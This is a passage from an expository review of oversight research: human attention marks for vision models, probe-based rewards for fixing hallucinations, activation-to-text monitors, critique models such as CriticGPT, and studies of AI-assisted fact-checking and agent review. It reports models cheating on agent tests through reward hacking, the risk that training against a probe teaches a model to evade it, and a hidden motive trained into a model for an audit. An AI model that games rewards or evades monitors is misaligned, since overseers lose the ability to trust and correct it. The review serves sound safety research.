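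On a version of the test where the common answers stayed the same, both methods lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. With fixed random regions instead of human marks, accuracy fell to 59.5% for HINT and 61.4% for SCR. The human marks may therefore have limited HINT's loss, but they did not raise accuracy above the original 64.4%.

### When the right regions matter

A different way of using the marks can produce a real gain, as Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VISFIS*, found. Their method combines four objectives, in addition to the usual one of giving the right answer:

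- **Sufficiency:** the model should still answer correctly when it sees only the marked regions.
- **Uncertainty:** when it sees only the unmarked regions, it should spread its probability evenly over the possible answers.
- **Invariance:** its importance scores for unmarked regions should be close to zero, much as in the penalty by Ross and colleagues.
- **Alignment:** its importance scores should resemble the human ones, as in HINT, although VisFIS compares the scores directly instead of comparing rankings.

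They tested the method on three sets of questions, and the common answers in the tests again differed from those in training. Only one set, VQA-HAT, had records of human attention, and they left out its yes-or-no and number questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| Random regions hidden, no marks | 39.1 | 31.7 | 29.3 |
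| HINT's objective | 38.0 | 32.0 | 27.4 |
| SCR's objective | 37.3 | 31.6 | 28.3 |
| VisFIS, relevant regions | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| VisFIS, random regions | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |

With the relevant regions, VisFIS did significantly better on all three tests than both kinds of training without marks. It also raised accuracy when the common answers stayed the same as in training, which HINT and SCR had not done in Shrestha and colleagues' experiments. With random regions, it did worse than training on right answers alone. This is good evidence that the location of the marks matters, but comparing relevant regions with random ones exaggerates how much. On CLEVR-XAI, relevant regions beat random ones by 10.5 points but beat the best training without marks by only 4.7.

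The researchers then randomized the regions for one objective at a time on CLEVR-XAI:

| Objective with random regions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 43.8% |
| Sufficiency | 36.7% |
| Alignment | 39.6% |
| Uncertainty | 41.9% |
| Invariance | 44.2% |

Random regions did the most harm to sufficiency, partly because each picture kept the same regions hidden throughout training, so the model sometimes had to give the right answer without ever seeing the evidence. They did not harm invariance, even though invariance resembles the penalty that worked well against the gray squares. In that experiment, the marks covered one misleading feature that the researchers had planted, whereas an unmarked region of an ordinary picture may be harmless.

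In the VisFIS results, the HINT and SCR objectives still gave no significant gain over training without marks, as Shrestha and colleagues would predict. But their finding does not extend to every way of using marks. Hiding the unmarked parts of the picture seems to work better than only ranking its regions.

The marks in VisFIS were also unusually good on two of the three tests. CLEVR-XAI uses computer-generated scenes, so its marks show exactly which objects matter, and the GQA marks came from a structured description of each picture. On VQA-HAT, where the marks came from records of human attention, training with them gained only 1.9 points over the best training without marks. Differences between the tests may partly explain the small gain, but human marks may also be less useful than perfect ones.

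Ying and colleagues also applied VisFIS to LXMERT, a stronger model already trained on many pictures paired with text, and it gained less. Its accuracy on the shifted CLEVR-XAI test rose from 73.8% to 74.8%, while the weaker model gained 7 points over training on right answers alone.

VisFIS improved accuracy without making the model's importance scores more like human ones on average. On CLEVR-XAI, the rank correlation between the two was 0.23 after VisFIS and 0.29 after ordinary training. One reason is that importance scores do not always reflect what a model uses. Ying and colleagues checked this by hiding or keeping the regions with the highest scores and measuring the effect on the model's answer. Where the scores passed this check, predictions were right about 90% of the time when the scores closely matched human ones, and about 12.5% of the time when the match was poorest. Where the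 scores failed the check, their similarity to human scores had almost no relation to accuracy. An overseer who sees a model highlight the right object therefore can't assume that the model is using it.

The tests may also hide some of the effect. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024), Reich and Schultz argue that a sound test should be impossible to pass without using the relevant part of the picture. They examined several tests with shifted answers, including one built from GQA in the same way as the VisFIS version. On that test, about two thirds of the correct answers were badly grounded for both LXMERT and the weaker model. Training can therefore improve either a model's score or where it looks without improving the other.

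### Human maps for recognizing objects

Image classifiers, which name the object in a picture, have benefited from much larger collections of human marks. For *Learning What and Where to Attend* (2018), Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues built an online game called ClickMe. Players saw a picture and the name of the object in it, then painted the parts most useful for recognizing the object. The game gave only the painted parts to a neural network, which had seven seconds to name the object. The game drew 1,235 players, who painted 472,946 maps for 196,499 pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories.

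The maps identified useful parts of the pictures. In a separate experiment, people had about half a second to decide whether a picture showed an animal. They reached their best accuracy when they saw just 6% of the pixels, chosen using the maps. When the pixels were chosen using maps of what tends to catch people's eyes, they needed the whole picture to reach their best accuracy.

Linsley and colleagues added an attention module to an image classifier and trained the module's weights to resemble the maps. Attention training had failed for Selvaraju and colleagues, but their model could use a question's wording to guess the answer, whereas an image classifier receives no question. The table shows the percentage of new pictures each version misclassified.

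| Training | ImageNet pictures from the game | All of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Attention module, no maps | 53.90 | 27.28 |
| Attention module, boxes drawn around the maps | 58.14 | 27.24 |
| Attention module, detailed maps | 49.29 | 26.17 |

The maps reduced errors by 4.6 percentage points on the smaller collection and by 1.1 on the full one, where only about 16% of the training pictures had maps. The boxes did not help, although they covered the same parts of each picture. This suggests that a pointer has to be fairly precise, and it counts against the view that any extra attention penalty would have worked as well. But boxes are a weaker control than random maps, because a box can include a lot of background.

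The learned attention also carried over to COCO, a different collection of pictures, without further training. The overlap between the areas the model attended to and the outlines of the objects was 0.26 with the maps and 0.03 without them, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) measured how closely the importance scores of 84 networks matched the ClickMe maps, as a percentage of the agreement among people. Among the more accurate networks, the match worsened as accuracy improved. The best match was 38%, while the most accurate network, which got 85.8% of the pictures right, matched at 22%. Image classifiers can evidently score well on ImageNet without looking where people look.

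The researchers then trained four networks with a "neural harmonizer", which penalizes differences between a network's importance scores and the human map at several levels of detail. For a vision transformer, a widely used type of network, the match rose from 28.7% to 72.6% and accuracy improved by 4%. Two of the other networks improved similarly, while the fourth matched the human map much better but was barely more accurate. As more of a picture became visible, the transformer's decisions also improved at a pace closer to people's, although the harmonizer did not train it to do this.

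These results show that alignment and accuracy can improve together. They are weaker evidence that the human locations caused the gain in accuracy, because the main experiments did not compare the harmonizer with the same penalty on random or mismatched maps, a comparison that the findings on HINT make important.

### Results since 2025

More recent studies find clearer effects on where models look than on how accurate they are. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) trained a vision transformer on records of where people's eyes had rested. It also included a control that earlier work lacked, a version trained on records shuffled between pictures. The version trained on the correct records matched human attention better on all five measures. This confirms that correct locations change what the model attends to, but not that they improve its answers.

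*CAMAL* (2026) used outlines of the relevant objects to guide a model's attention. The model's attention consistently matched the outlines better and more reliably showed what the model was using. Accuracy on new data improved or stayed about the same, and the study describes the gains in task performance as "more modest and context-dependent".

*Divisive Decisions* (2025) used human marks to train classifiers that choose between two classes. The marks did not improve results on data like the training data, and they helped on only one of the tests with different data. In that test, which involved detecting computer-generated faces, the score rose from 0.602 to 0.651, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training with both human and inverted marks gave the same improvement.

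Models can also become less dependent on shortcuts without anyone marking the relevant parts of the images. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), Gowda, Jain and colleagues inserted part of a language model, with its weights frozen, between a vision network and its classifier. They trained the system on photographs of faces in which almost all the women were blonde and almost all the men were not. Accuracy on women who were not blonde rose from 27.7% to 53.8%. The gain was smaller for water birds shown against land, from 12.5% to 20.2%. Images of the network's activity suggested that it had shifted from hair color and background toward more relevant features.

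It is less clear how much marks would help today's large vision-language models. Fel and colleagues did not apply the harmonizer to CLIP, an influential model trained on pictures and captions, because of the cost, and they thought doing so might require more human maps than ClickMe had collected. The small gain for LXMERT suggests that a model with broad earlier training learns less from marks. But LXMERT already answered most of the CLEVR-XAI questions correctly, and marks might help a larger model more on pictures it still often misreads.

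## Using a model's internal activity to point it to its own doubtful claims

In the vision experiments, the marks came from people or from detailed descriptions of the pictures, but they can also come from the model itself. A language model's internal activity often contains information about whether a claim it is writing is true. A probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from that activity, can extract it. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes both to point a model to claims it should reconsider and to grade its response. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, and call their method reinforcement learning from feature rewards.

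The model was Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with 12 billion weights. The researchers gave it questions that call for long, detailed answers, on subjects such as medicine, law and history. The average answer contained about 64 checkable claims, and 17 or 18 of them were hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements presented as fact.

Although the probes used Gemma's own internal activity, they were trained on judgments from a more capable model rather than a weaker overseer. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted about 5 million claims from Gemma's answers, checked them with web searches, and graded about 660,000 of Gemma's attempts to deal with the unsupported ones.

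### One claim from start to finish

In one answer, Gemma cited a 1984 book called *Machine Learning* by L. Valiant, published by Springer. Leslie Valiant is a real computer scientist, but there is no such book. The system handles a claim like this in six stages:

1. One probe predicts whether each token belongs to the same claim as the token before it, which separates the citation from the text around it. This gives a location without any judgment of whether the claim is true.
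2. A second probe estimates the probability that the claim is a hallucination. This is a verdict on a single claim. If the estimate is at least 70%, the software flags the claim.
3. In a separate conversation, the software shows Gemma the answer, says that a grader flagged this claim as possibly hallucinated, and asks Gemma to maintain, retract or correct it. The message is a pointer combined with a tentative verdict, and it doesn't supply the right content.
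4. Gemma writes a short note that carries out its choice. Here it wrote that no such book was known and that Valiant's main contributions had appeared in research papers.
5. Another probe estimates the probability that the note resolves the error. There is one such probe for corrections and one for retractions, and both give verdicts. During training, this estimate supplies most of the reward. During use, it can select the best of 32 notes.
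6. The software can insert the note directly after the claim, so that Gemma has it in view while writing the rest of the answer.

Gemini judged that this note fixed the error. Other notes failed because the flag marked a whole claim without showing which part was wrong. In an answer about *Eisner v. Macomber*, a real US Supreme Court decision, Gemma invented a businessman called Sigmund Eisner and a company called Macomber Industries. When the software flagged the claim, Gemma retracted too much by suggesting that the case itself did not exist.

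Training rewarded only the notes. Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so Prasad and colleagues limited the reward for retractions and lowered it further whenever they exceeded 40% of the notes. If *p* is the probe's estimate of success, a correction earned up to *p* and a retraction earned about

0.65 × (*p* − λ),

where λ rose while retractions were too common and fell while they were too rare. With *p* at 0.8 and λ at 0.3, a correction would earn 0.8 and a retraction about 0.33. Early in training, the model mostly retracted. After 60 steps, it was properly retracting 50% of the hallucinations that the probes caught but fixing only 3%. By step 360, it was retracting 36% and fixing 17%. Before training, the figures were 13% and 4%.

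### Where the 58% reduction comes from

With the notes inserted in the text and the best of 32 chosen each time, the trained model's answers contained 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model's. The reduction has three parts, each measured in percentage points of the original number:

- Training accounts for 10 points. Without any flags, the trained model wrote 15.8 hallucinations per answer, compared with 17.5 before.
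- Inserting the notes accounts for 35 points. With notes in the text, the model wrote only 9.6 hallucinations per answer.
- Repairing flagged claims accounts for 13 points. The notes resolved about 3.1 hallucinations per answer, but they also cast doubt on about 0.9 sound claims that the probes had flagged by mistake.

That leaves about 7.4 hallucinations per answer. The probes caught only 56% of the hallucinations in these answers. Of those they caught, the model fixed 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled 42%.

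Prasad and colleagues also reported enough detail to calculate the reduction for other combinations. The table gives the results when the model writes one note per flagged claim instead of choosing the best of 32.

| Model | No flags | Flags, notes kept out of the text | Flags, notes inserted in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0% | 6% | 31% |
| Trained | 10% | 31% | 57% |

The untrained model with inserted notes did as well as the trained model with its notes kept separate, so flagging doubtful claims while the model writes can help a lot without changing its weights. But the benefit depends on continued monitoring. When the flags stop, the untrained model loses all of its gain, and the trained model keeps only 10 of the full 58 points.

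Those 10 points are still evidence of transfer. Training rewarded the model only for dealing with flagged claims, not for writing a better initial answer, yet its answers to new questions improved. It made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so the improvement did not come from saying less. This is near transfer, because the new questions came from the same collection as the training questions. The model's scores on ten standard tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed, apart from a 2-point fall on one.

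The type of training seems to matter. When the researchers trained Gemma to imitate notes from the data used for the probes, hallucinations fell by 39% with flags and inserted notes but did not fall without flags. They evaluated only one such run. As in Song and colleagues' experiments with written critiques, a model can get better at using feedback without improving when it receives none.

### What the inserted notes do

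About 26 points of the untrained model's 31% reduction came from Gemma writing fewer hallucinations in the first place when its earlier notes were in view. The other 5 or so came from repairing claims that the software flagged. The notes typically begin with a phrase such as "actually, let me check that", and Prasad and colleagues suggest that reading them makes the model more cautious.

The trained model showed some of that caution by making fewer claims, about 59 per answer with inserted notes, down from about 64. But the share of claims that were hallucinations also fell, from 28% to 16%, so most of the improvement came from greater accuracy.

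It is unclear how much the locations of the flags contributed, because the study had no wrong-pointer control, in which the software would flag claims at random. If random flags made the rest of the answer equally accurate, the flags would be working as a general warning, much as random image regions worked as well as relevant ones in training some vision models. The location must matter for repairs, since the model can't correct an error in a claim that has none, but repairs are the smaller part of the gain.

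Inserted notes can also do harm. In about 3% of answers, a mistaken note derailed the rest of the answer. In an answer about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, another real case, the model wrote that it was not familiar with any such case. It then repeatedly made statements about the case and immediately retracted them.

Training also turned the flag into something close to a plain verdict of "wrong". Before training, Gemma maintained 37% of the sound claims that the probes flagged by mistake, but afterwards it maintained almost none. This happened because the reward scheme gave nothing for maintaining a claim, even a true one. However, the untrained model was not very selective about which claims it maintained. In the data collected for the probes, it also maintained 39.5% of the unsupported claims it was asked about.

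The probes found information that Gemma could not readily express in words. The researchers had the untrained model write 256 notes about each flagged claim, then compared two ways of choosing the best one. Notes chosen by the probes resolved about 34% of the caught hallucinations, compared with 22% when Gemma rated its own notes from 1 to 10 and 17% when it wrote only one note. The probes had an advantage in this comparison because they had learned from Gemini's grades, while Gemma had no such training. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's written ratings made the model hallucinate more.

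Probes are also cheap to run. Prasad and colleagues estimate that grading the first 300 steps of training with Gemini and web search would have cost at least $344,000. Grading with probes cost about $3,800, not counting the labels needed to train them. Gemini also judged the final results, with much the same instructions as were used to produce those labels, so the results may share its errors. To reduce this risk, the researchers checked more than 500 of its judgments by hand.

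### The objection to training against a probe

Many safety researchers are wary of using probes to reward models. A probe is useful for monitoring because a model's internal activity reveals something that its text may not. If training rewards the model based on a probe's output, the model may learn to evade the probe instead of changing its behavior. Developers could then no longer use the probe to detect the misbehavior that remains.

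Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent this by running the reward probe on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy processes the notes that the model in training writes, and the probe reads the copy's activity. Training can change what the model writes but not how the frozen copy represents it. The model could still learn to write notes that mislead the probe, so the researchers added checks that the notes were readable and specific. They also penalized the model for drifting too far from a reference model, which was the original model for the first 192 steps and then a copy of the trained model taken at that point.

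The results suggest that this worked. Gemini's grades, which the model was not trained on directly, improved along with the reward. The probes also still worked on the trained model's activity. When the reward probes chose among 32 notes, about 55% of the caught hallucinations were resolved, whether the probes read the trained model's activity or the original model's. The separate hallucination-detection probe caught 61% of the hallucinations in the trained model's unmodified answers, compared with 62% before training. This second result is weaker evidence, because training never rewarded the model for satisfying that probe.

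The evidence covers one behavior in one fairly small model over 360 training steps. Prasad and colleagues say that learning to repair claims was easier for the model than learning to evade the probe, but that this could change with more training.

### Choosing what a model learns from each example

Goodfire sees this work as an early example of a broader approach, which it calls intentional design in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. A training example usually teaches a model several things at once. Goodfire proposes using interpretability tools, which identify what parts of a model's activity represent, to see what an example would teach and then keep only the intended lessons. Written feedback would specify those lessons.

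The essay illustrates this with text in which a model does basic arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Ordinary training on such text improves the model's arithmetic and also teaches it to talk like a pirate. To separate the two, the researchers break the training update down by feature, a direction in the model's activity that corresponds to a recognizable concept. For feature *j*, they calculate

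*s*ⱼ = (1/*T*) Σₜ *a*ⱼₜ (*v*ⱼ · *g*ₜ),

where *T* is the number of tokens, *a*ⱼₜ is how active the feature is at token *t*, *v*ⱼ is the feature's direction, and *g*ₜ is the gradient, which shows how changes in the activity at that token would affect the training objective. A large score means that the example bears strongly on that feature. The breakdown revealed pirate speech, but also incidental lessons such as encouraging language and phrases beginning with "So".

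Someone could then write "I wish you would stop talking like a pirate", and software would match the comment to the features labeled as pirate speech and block those changes. The comment would point to part of the model instead of part of its answer. Removing the pirate directions from the update fails, because the model learns the same style another way. Goodfire says other algorithms avoid this problem, but the essay gives no measurements for the pirate example.

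So far, the company reports that its techniques can shape relatively simple behaviors, for example by making a model learn selectively or unlearn something. It hopes to specify complex behaviors in ordinary language, or to have a language model with a written set of principles decide what another model should learn from each example. That would require a much better understanding of how models work internally, including how the meaning of a feature changes during training. The hallucination experiment does not test this part of the proposal, because its probes supplied scores as rewards and nobody used written feedback to select among the changes in an update.

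Intentional design raises a second objection to using interpretability in training. If developers use interpretability tools to shape a model, those tools may no longer provide an independent check on the result. Goodfire suggests training with tools that need few resources and keeping different, more resource-intensive ones for testing. It acknowledges that this solution is hypothetical and that tools built on the same assumptions could miss the same problems.

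Detection has advanced further than selective training. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating. Three large open models cheated in 50 to 96% of their attempts at common tests for AI agents, depending on the model and the test. The probes caught cases that another language model missed when reading the models' written reasoning. But Goodfire says it is still researching how to use the probes to stop models from learning to cheat.

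### Turning internal activity into text

A probe can find only the property it was trained to find, but tools that translate internal activity into ordinary language could draw attention to problems nobody thought to look for. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one such tool, which uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first turns a piece of the model's activity into a written explanation, and the second reconstructs the activity from the explanation alone. Training rewards explanations that allow an accurate reconstruction.

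Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, measure the accuracy as

1 − (average squared reconstruction error) / (variance of the activity).

A reconstruction score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activity, and 1 is perfect. The tools reached 0.6 to 0.8. A good reconstruction does not guarantee a true explanation. The explanations usually get the general theme right but sometimes describe details that are not in the text the model was processing. Claims that recur across neighboring tokens are more likely to be true.

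Human researchers can still use these explanations as pointers and check them by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

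In a more formal test, an AI auditor had to work out the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. It succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with the explanations and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. Anthropic noted in May 2026 that the tool writes hundreds of tokens for every piece of activity it explains, which made it impractical for large-scale monitoring during training.

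Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that by December, Anthropic was running production monitors built on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. These tools are increasingly needed because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey's team has found translating this activity more tractable than fully explaining a model's mechanisms, but does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

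## Helping human graders with criticisms, evidence or verdicts

An AI assistant can also direct the attention of a person who grades a model's answers. The assistant may offer criticism of an answer, evidence about it, or a verdict of its own. The person then gives a verdict, which developers use to train the model or to decide whether to trust it. Good help makes the person's verdicts more accurate and avoids over-reliance, where the person accepts the assistant's judgment when it is wrong.

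### Detecting a flaw and stating it

Early work on this kind of help used critique models, which are models trained to criticize answers. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI had such models criticize summaries of texts. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't, according to *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025).

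Saunders and colleagues also compared how well a model detects flaws with how well it describes them. A model may give a bad answer a low rating and still fail to write a critique that shows a person what is wrong. Their measurements suggested that even large models could detect problems that they left out of their critiques. This gap matters for oversight because a person can check a critique but has to take a bare rating on trust.

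Some knowledge may be very hard to state. Recchia and colleagues give the example of a model that has to convince a judge that its prediction of the next word in an unfinished document is right. The model may predict the word well but be unable to list all the patterns behind its prediction. If training rewards it for convincing the judge, it may learn to choose a less likely word that is easier to defend.

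### Training a critic on planted bugs

OpenAI's CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to review computer code, brought critique models closer to practical use (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). CriticGPT quotes part of a program and comments on the problem there, so each comment shows graders both where to look and what is wrong. In one example, ChatGPT had written a program that was supposed to open only files in the folder "/safedir", but it only checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT quoted the check and warned that a folder with a similar name would also pass it.

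The training used bugs that people had planted:

1. A contractor edits code written by ChatGPT to add a subtle bug. For example, a function that should create several separate lists instead creates several references to the same list, so a change to one changes them all.
2. The contractor describes the bug as if they had found it in a code review. They also check that an existing critic misses it in at least one of three attempts.
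3. The contractor compares three AI critiques with their own description, rating each for overall quality and for whether it catches the bug.
4. A reward model learns to predict the quality ratings, and reinforcement learning trains CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

Planting a bug gives the contractor something definite to look for in each critique. When there was no known bug, contractors agreed less often about which critique was better, and critics trained only on such comparisons performed much worse.

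Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring bugs and in more than 80% of cases on code with planted bugs. The natural bugs were probably easier for people, because another person had already caught each of them. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program, but they made fewer comments than the models.

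CriticGPT also invented bugs more often than the human reviewers did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more false or trivial complaints. To control this trade-off, the researchers generated several critiques of each program and chose the one with the highest score, where

score = *r* + λ*n*.

Here *r* is the reward model's rating, *n* is the number of passages the critique quotes, and λ is how much each quoted passage adds to the score. Suppose one critique has a rating of 1.0 and quotes two passages, and a second has a rating of 0.4 and quotes five. If λ is 0.1, the first scores higher, at 1.2 to 0.9. If λ is 0.3, the second scores higher, at 1.9 to 1.6. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would produce the best training data.

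Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone, and reported fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT alone. However, their critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. The contractors mainly filtered its comments, often deleting them and less often adding new ones.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that one person had rated as flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases they lowered the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second reviewer rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. This comparison overstates how much reading the critiques helped, because CriticGPT had also selected the answers that were reviewed with critiques.

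Because of the cost, McAleese and colleagues did not train a model on the improved human verdicts. They assumed that catching more bugs would produce a better model, but noted that a critic could introduce consistent errors into the training data.

### Checking whether a grader found the real flaw

A grader can reject a bad answer for the wrong reason. If an experiment records only whether graders accept or reject each answer, this counts as a success, even though the same reasoning might fail on the next answer. Researchers can detect such cases if they know where the errors are.

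*FindTheFlaws* provides five collections of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an artificial language. Experts have either confirmed that each solution is correct or marked its errors. Researchers can use these annotations to test whether a critique identifies a real flaw or merely persuades people to reject a flawed answer.

The marks could also help explain why a method fails on harder questions. In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers before a judge. If the judge's accuracy falls as the questions get harder, the judge may be confused, or the debaters may be relying more on plausible but false arguments. Comparing the arguments with the marked errors would help researchers distinguish these two causes. The collections can also help researchers choose a model to play the weaker overseer, since some models find far fewer of the errors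 than others.

### What to show a fact-checker

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (October 2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared nine ways of helping people judge whether a sentence is accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers by Google's chatbot Gemini. Three trained raters labeled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the study treated the majority label as correct.

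The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to check facts with a search engine. It checked each sentence 50 times, and its most common label counted as its judgment. Its confidence was the share of usable checks that agreed with that label.

The assistant was right on 87.7% of all the sentences, and individual people without help on 75.1%. People did better only where the assistant was unsure, so the researchers compared the displays on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less. On these, the assistant was right 60.5% of the time and unassisted people 67.3%.

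The assistant's output had five parts. Suppose the sentence states that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C.

- The search results list the assistant's queries, the web pages it found, and a short extract from each page.
- The evidence is the assistant's selection of the most relevant quotations from those extracts. One might give an adult's daily requirement as 40 mg, and another might report that 100 g of strawberries contain 58.8 mg.
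- The reasoning breaks the sentence into claims and explains what the evidence shows about each one.
- The label is the assistant's verdict, such as "accurate".
- The confidence is a percentage, such as 95%.

Each display showed some of these parts, except for a debate display, which showed one full case for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate". A different group of people recruited online used each display, and another group had no help. All the assisted groups saw warnings that the information might be misleading. The table shows how often people were right when the assistant's own label was right and when it was wrong. "Higher" and "lower" mean statistically significant differences from the group without help.

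| What people saw | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% (higher) | 64.0% (no significant change) |
| Evidence and reasoning, with or without confidence | Higher | No significant change |
| Label | Higher | No significant change |
| Label and confidence | Higher | Lower |
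| Evidence, reasoning and label | 86% (higher) | About 45% (lower) |
| Evidence, reasoning, label and confidence | 84% (higher) | Lower |
| Debate | No significant change | No significant change |

Only the display of search results with evidence significantly raised overall accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3%. Adding the reasoning and the label helped people more when the assistant was right, but hurt them much more when it was wrong. Overall accuracy with that display was 69.8%, which implies that people were right only about 45% of the time when the assistant was wrong, worse than chance and worse than they would have done with no help.

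The quoted evidence came from the search results, so it added no new text and only directed people to the parts that the assistant considered most relevant. The search results alone left overall accuracy almost unchanged, at 68.7%. This suggests that the selection mattered, although the difference between the two displays was not statistically significant. There was also no control that directed people to the wrong parts, such as a display with quotations chosen at random.

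The evidence may also have conveyed a verdict. For each sentence, the researchers showed the output of a check that had reached the assistant's most common label, so the quotations may have favored that label. But people did no worse with the evidence when the label was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations may still have been useful even though the assistant had drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

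The study is weaker evidence about labels shown alone. The drop in accuracy was significant only when confidence was added to the label, but the estimated drops with and without it may have been similar. The largest nonsignificant drop for any display was almost the same size as the drop for the label with confidence. The main result for evidence is also uncertain, because its *p*-value of 0.023 would not be significant after a standard correction for testing nine displays.

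### Practice and payment

The advantage of evidence disappeared among more experienced raters. In a later round open to people who had already done the task, unassisted accuracy on the 280 sentences was 74.1%. Showing evidence made no significant difference, and showing every part of the output lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

The study does not show whether pointers train an overseer to work better without them. The later raters may have improved through practice alone, and the researchers did not compare people who had previously used evidence with people who had worked without it.

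People over-relied on the assistant even when offered double their hourly pay for getting at least 80% of their ratings right. When the assistant was wrong, people who saw its evidence, reasoning and label did significantly worse than people without help. People who saw only the evidence got 72.4% of ratings right overall, compared with 68.9% for unassisted people offered the same bonus, a difference that could be due to chance.

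In the later round, accuracy depended more on who judged each sentence than on what people were shown. The assistant alone was 87.7% accurate. When people judged the low-confidence sentences and the assistant judged the rest, combined accuracy was 90.3% if the people had no help and 90.5% if they saw evidence. Both combined figures use the majority of several human ratings.

### Explanations and second candidates

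Evidence was also popular in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), which asked 208 people to assess an AI fact-checker's verdicts on eight claims. Everyone saw the verdict and its certainty and could open two documents containing evidence. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw neither.

People chose to use the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations don't necessarily cause over-reliance when people can easily read the evidence.

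This does not contradict Jain and colleagues' finding of harm, because the two studies made different comparisons. Every group in Warren and colleagues' study saw a verdict, so the study can't show whether verdicts made people accept more errors than they would have without help. It also can't measure the benefit of evidence, since everyone had access to it. People chose between using the verdict and doing more research, so those who declined a wrong verdict had not necessarily found the error.

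Explanations reduced how much people looked at the evidence. Without an explanation, 83% of people opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. An assistant that explains its verdict may therefore discourage people from checking it, even when the evidence is one click away.

Showing more than one possible answer is another way to avoid pushing people toward a single verdict. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, on questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long texts and deception. People saw the two answers GPT-5-mini ranked as most likely, each with a short explanation. On 122 questions where the model had low confidence, human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. But the model alone scored 37.7%, so people did hardly better than they would have by copying its answers.

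Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and by a non-significant 5.3 points where it was wrong. Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance. Jain and colleagues found the same pattern for evidence, with gains of 8.0 and 2.5 points, and treated it as ideal because the help did no harm. By that standard, the two candidate answers did not cause over-reliance either, though they helped people more with adopting right answers than with catching wrong ones.

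The order of the answers may have acted as a verdict. People tended to settle on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was right. They also used wrong suggestions as shortcuts on tedious tasks. The suggestions worked best when they made checking easier, for instance by giving people a specific idea to test against a long text.

### Reviewing an agent's work

An AI agent may take dozens of steps to complete a task, so a person reviewing its work has a lot to check. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of this problem, with 12 people in each. They used Magentic-UI, a system in which an agent browses the web and records its actions.

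In the first study, people often missed small errors that changed the result. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and guessed it, and only half of the people affected noticed.

The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. People caught 39% of the wrong results with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the comparison is rough. But people who accepted a wrong result often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, which suggests that an overview of the steps can hide a mistake within one of them.

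In the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the relevant parts of the agent's record and highlighted those parts. Each person reviewed four results with this display and four with the ordinary record. Half of the results were wrong.

| Measure | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Right judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
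| Confidence when people caught an error (1 to 7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The reported averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with each display. Accuracy rose slightly because they mistakenly rejected two sound results with the ordinary record and none with the new display. People found errors about 40 seconds faster with the highlights, but confidence rose most among those who had missed an error. With only 12 people, all of these estimates are uncertain.

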